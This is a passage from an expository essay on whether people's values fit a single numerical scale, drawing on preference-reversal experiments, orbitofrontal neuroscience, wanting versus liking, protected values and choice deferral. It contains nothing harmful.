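Researchers who fit scores to people's choices assume that the answers don't depend much on how they ask the question. If the visit is worth 7 to Mara and the violin 6, she should choose the visit over the violin and also put a higher price on it. In 1971 two psychologists described pairs of bets for which people regularly choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

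### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. The students first chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for.

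Participants chose the safer bet about half the time, but they asked a higher price for the riskier one in 88% of cases. Nearly three quarters of them (127) asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. They rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs where they later reversed themselves as in the other pairs, so they weren't indifferent when they chose.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people process the bets differently in the two tasks. Someone who prices a bet starts from the amount she could win and lowers it, usually by too little, to allow for the bet's other features. A 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any lowering, whereas a 33% chance of $16 needs a lot. When she chooses between bets, she has no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs supports this. The size of the prizes affected people's prices but not their choices, while the size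 of the losses affected their choices but not their prices.

The same pattern appeared when the bets were real. In a third experiment, 14 students played for money with a roulette wheel, after long instructions and several chances to change their answers. They chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in only 5%. The researchers then tried to persuade eleven of them to change these answers. Six agreed easily, and three agreed only after hearing how a money pump could drain their points. The other two insisted that their answers expressed their true feelings.

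Economists were sceptical. David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to show that the effect came from a flaw in the psychologists' methods, such as weak incentives, but the reversals persisted under their controls and were at least as common among the subjects who played for real money. Later researchers found reversals with other kinds of reward. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* (2024), people chose a smaller, sooner reward over a larger, later one 74% of the time, but bid more for the smaller reward only 31% of the time.

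### Could it all be noise?

People make mistakes, so a person with one stable preference will sometimes contradict herself. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this explanation with a model in which a proportion p of people truly prefer the safer bet, and everyone makes errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The frequencies of the four combinations of answers determine p × (1 − p). In the first experiment, this product is about 0.29, but it cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits the data exactly.

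Still, the model can come close to the observed results. Suppose everyone prefers the riskier bet but chooses carelessly, picking the safer one 45% of the time, and prices carefully, pricing the safer one higher only 10% of the time. They would then make the standard reversal in 0.45 × 0.9 = 40.5% of cases and the opposite one in 0.55 × 0.1 = 5.5%. The actual figures were 42.5% and 3.1%. Adding a minority who prefer the safer bet can bring the model even closer.

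In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) work out which results are possible if nobody's preferences change between choosing and pricing. They let people differ in their preferences and let choices be noisier than prices. Even on their strictest assumptions, only 45% of the results from 323 earlier experiments fall outside the possible range, and only 20% do so by more than sampling error could explain. Most of the published reversals, taken one at a time, are therefore weak evidence against stable preferences.

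But this is partly because the test is weak. For a second set of experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues had both choices and prices from the same people. They also assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, and they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. A rejection could also mean that this assumption is wrong. People were more cautious when choosing than when pricing in about half the groups and less cautious in the other half, which was not the expected pattern.

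Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets on all three occasions, yet had priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices. Random errors would seldom repeat so consistently, though the experimenter had reminded him of his first two answers before he gave the third. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, favour an explanation that combines imprecise evaluations with a tendency to overprice long shots. They give the same explanation for their finding that people take longer over choices that end in a reversal.

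### Preferences that people make up as they go

If both of the student's answers were sincere, he may have had no ranking of the bets until somebody asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic later defended this idea as the theory of constructed preferences, which holds that people work out an answer on the spot from whatever the question makes easy to use.

The theory doesn't specify how they work it out, and there is evidence against one plausible suggestion. A student in the third experiment said that a bet's worth to him changed when he wasn't comparing it with anything. If that explains reversals, people should reverse less often when they have both bets in mind while setting their prices. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, asked 96 people to draw each bet as it came up and keep the record in front of them.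 They reversed more often than the 101 who kept no record. Experience seems to help more. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people watch the bets being played beforehand. Standard reversals became less common but were still more common than the opposite kind.

A stronger version of the theory implies that choosing something can make a person prefer it. *Does choice change preferences?* reports a large preregistered experiment with real money that found no such effect for lotteries. People may construct an answer when asked what they prefer, without forming new preferences every time they act.

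These results are weak evidence about what people value. Few people have a settled view about a one-in-three chance of $16, so they may have to invent one when asked. The two questions may also be about different things. Pricing a bet means saying what it is worth, at least in money, while choosing between bets means saying which one you want to play. Someone could sincerely think one bet is worth more and still want to play the other.

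Partly to rule this out, Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked only about what would be right, not about prices or what people wanted for themselves. In three studies, a total of 500 participants compared pairs of programmes for cancer patients, one of which saved more lives while the other caused less suffering. Some participants said which programme was more ethical, or rated both. Others filled in the survival figure that would make the two equally ethical. Those who filled in a figure gave more weight to survival than those who chose or rated, and the same thing happened when each person did more than one task.

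So judgements of worth can shift with the question too. But survival and suffering counted in every version, and only their relative weight changed. If people's values are like this, a list of what they value is more reliable than the exact weights assigned to the items. If Mara's weight of 0.4 for music came from asking her to choose, it might have been 0.5 if somebody had instead asked her how many hours of practice would make up for a missed visit.

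### Juice and the orbitofrontal cortex

One could look for the scale in the brain instead of asking questions. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey takes one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to it. The experimenters used ratios like this to interpret the cells' activity. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) lists three groups of cells that this line of work identified: those that follow the value of one of the juices on offer, those that follow the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and those that signal which juice it chooses.

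If these cells carry the values that monkeys choose by, that would support realism about utilities. Correlation alone can't establish that they do, so experimenters have interfered with the cells directly. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) concluded that the signals influence what a monkey chooses. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), a weak electric current in the area disrupts the comparison between the juices without changing the value of each offer.

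In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally stores value as a single quantity, on a cardinal scale, that is comparable across all goods. An animal pays more attention to a juice it prefers and moves more vigorously to get it, so a cell that seems to track value may be tracking attention or vigour instead. They also point out that we can't measure value independently of choice. If we let the value of an apple depend on whether the animal has just eaten an orange and on where it was looking, we can fit any behaviour, but the values no longer explain it.

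Hayden and Niv add that people and animals may not need to calculate values in order to choose. For example, a person using the "priority heuristic" compares two gambles on one feature, stops if that decides the choice, and otherwise moves on to the next feature. This rule reproduces several well-known patterns in risky choice, including some circular preferences. An animal could also learn directly which action to take in which circumstances, from evaluations that apply only to the options in front of it. Hayden and Niv allow that the brain can calculate a value when two options are close, but they deny that it does so in most choices.

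The cells' firing rates adapt to the range of offers, which poses a problem for both sides. The same offer has a bigger effect when the range is narrow. Suppose an offer worth 2 raises a cell's firing by 4 spikes a second when offers go up to 10. When they go up only to 2, the same offer raises it by 20. A given firing rate therefore doesn't represent a fixed amount of value. But the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so rescaling does no harm as long as the values of both juices stay in proportion. If only one juice's range narrowed and nothing corrected for it, the monkey should start to favour that juice. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that preferences don't change when the ranges do, and infers that a later stage in the circuit makes the correction.

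Attempts to switch the area off haven't settled the matter either. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports the result stated in its title, but only for one part of the area. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the evidence from lesions as conflicting and notes that value signals also appear in several other regions. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) still included the theory that the area represents value among the accounts it reviewed.

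*Bridging across functional models* (2021) offers a compromise in which the area is a network that computes a value from an object's attributes. The signals would then be real, but they would result from evaluating the object rather than retrieving a stored value. This fits the evidence on reversals rather well, since a network that receives different attributes when the question changes would produce a different number.

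Whichever side is right, these experiments are about what monkeys want. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (2021) explains that "subjective value" in this field refers to what an individual chooses, not to how pleasant it feels. If Watson is right that other animals have no valuational system, a monkey has only the first of Mara's two columns, and finding how its brain represents that column would tell us little about the second.

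### Wanting, liking and dieting

Even the first column may combine two different things. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "wanting", the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. He and his colleagues measure liking in rats by their facial expressions, because rats lick their lips at sugar much as babies do. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips at sugar. Rats with extra dopamine work harder for sugar but show no more signs of enjoying it.

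In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge trained rats to expect a squirt of revoltingly salty water whenever a certain lever appeared. The rats kept away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had never had a pleasant experience with it. So an animal can want something it has never liked.

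Mara's craving could be like this. Her desire for a cigarette might rate a 9, and her enjoyment of it, once lit, a 2. This helps explain how a person can strongly desire something that doesn't seem good to them. But it doesn't show what she values, because neither pleasure nor craving is the same as valuing.

Carruthers (2023) holds in *On Valence* that feelings do share a scale. Every emotion, mood and felt desire has a valence, meaning it is pleasant or unpleasant to some degree. When people choose by imagining how each option feels, they generally take the one with the best overall valence. The brain handles good and bad feelings in largely separate networks, but people can still weigh one against the other. Beliefs also affect valence, so a wine tastes better to someone who expects it to be good. Mara's view that smoking is a waste of an evening could therefore make the thought of it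 less attractive. But in Carruthers's theory, valence represents how biologically good or bad something is for an organism, which isn't what Mara means when she calls a visit worthwhile.

The best-known experiment on how judgement and appetite combine is by Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009). They asked 37 dieters to rate foods for taste and for health. In a brain scanner, the dieters then chose between each food and a neutral alternative. Some showed good self-control, usually turning down tasty but unhealthy foods, and others didn't. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain near the midline, tracked how much the person wanted the food when deciding. This activity reflected both taste and health ratings in the dieters with good self-control, but only taste ratings in the others. A second region, towards the side of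 the brain, was more active when people resisted tasty but unhealthy foods.

This looks like a weighted sum, with a weight on health that is near zero for some dieters. It suggests that when people act on a considered aim, the aim contributes to the same signal as the appetite instead of overriding it through a separate process. If so, a single number might describe the last step before a choice quite well, even in someone as conflicted as Mara. But a health rating records a belief about food. A dieter can rate cauliflower as very healthy and not care about her health tonight, or care more about having one good meal with friends. Nobody asked the dieters which choice they thought was best, so we can't tell from the experiment whether those who ate the chocolate were acting against their values.

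### Things people won't put a price on

Mara would probably refuse to name a price for never seeing her brother again. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca use the term "protected values" for values that people say they won't trade for anything, especially money. In 1997, they reported that people with such values often denied that the amount of harm mattered, as though destroying one species were as bad as destroying many.

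Taken literally, a protected value has absolute priority over other values, which a single scale of real numbers often can't represent. But people don't seem to mean it literally. In 2000 Baron and Sarah Leshner reported that many people gave up their protected values after thinking about counterexamples, and would accept a trade if the harm was small or unlikely enough. A very large finite number would describe those people better than absolute priority does.

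Offering money can make people refuse a deal more firmly. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues described hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees. People who regarded the land or the right of return as sacred were angrier about a deal when it came with a large payment than when it didn't. They softened when the other side made a painful symbolic concession. On any scale that simply adds money to everything else, the payment should have made the deal better. To represent these people's values by numbers, we would have to treat "giving up the land" and "selling the land" as different outcomes, and rank selling it as worse.

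Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that people object even to thinking about some trade-offs. They described a hospital manager who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving one boy or use the money for the hospital's other needs. Readers thought badly of him if he chose the other needs, but they also thought less of him for saving the boy after long deliberation than for saving him at once. When he had to choose between two boys, readers thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time. In the first case, readers partly valued his refusal to weigh the boy's life against money, and a ranking of what happens to the boy leaves this out. Scores for actions could still include it if considering the price counts as an action.

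Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people lack a common scale even for everyday choices such as cameras, flats and jobs. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One scores 62 on a citation-based measure of publications and 4 out of 10 for teaching, while the other scores 40 and 7. They see no further quantity, such as "academic quality", that the university could use to judge whether a 22-point lead in publications outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching.

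Walasek and Brown expect people who lack such a quantity to fall back on rankings, which can make their preferences circular. Suppose three jobs rank A, B, C on pay, B, C, A on hours, and C, A, B on location. Someone who prefers whichever of two jobs ranks higher on more of these will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They point out that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, limits every method that uses only rankings.

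The case against a common scale is indirect, as its proponents acknowledge, because it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist. They argue that many odd patterns in choice are less puzzling without such a scale. But noise and changing attention could produce some of the same patterns. Appointment committees also do decide that a small loss in research is worth a big gain in teaching, though they may be making up that trade-off as they decide, as the theory of constructed preferences would predict.

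### Waiting, tossing a coin and declining to answer

In nearly all these experiments people had to give an answer. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) let people put off the choice. They described a one-day sale with a popular Sony CD player at $99, and about a third of people said they would wait to learn more before buying. When the shop also had a better Aiwa player at $169, nearly half preferred to wait. Someone with a fixed number for each option wouldn't switch to waiting, because if the Sony beats waiting, adding another player can't make waiting the best option. People might have taken the second bargain as a sign that more were coming, just as Sen's guest learned something about the tea from the offer of cocaine. But they may also have waited because they couldn't decide which player was better.

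Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) told people that they would face the same choice between two lotteries several times in a row. Many switched between the lotteries, and some would pay a little to let a coin toss decide. A person who maximises expected utility has no reason to pay for this, because a toss between two options can't be better than the better of the two. Since these people knew the choice was the same each time, they weren't being forgetful or careless. Perhaps they wanted to hedge because they weren't sure of their own preferences.

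Some evidence also suggests that forcing people to choose creates part of the inconsistency that researchers find. Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) had people choose between headphones and allowed some of them to put off the decision at a small cost. When these people did choose, their choices were more consistent than those of people who had to choose every time. We would expect this if people have no ranking for some pairs and their forced answers about those pairs are little better than guesses.

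Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked the question most directly. They let people state that they couldn't rank two gambles, and about 40% did so at least once, though not often. The same people contradicted themselves more when they had to choose. A set of utility functions would describe them better than a single one. The gambles were for money, and most people have had little reason to form views about such gambles. They have usually thought harder about their families and their work, but careers differ in many more ways than gambles do, so it would be surprising if people could always rank careers.
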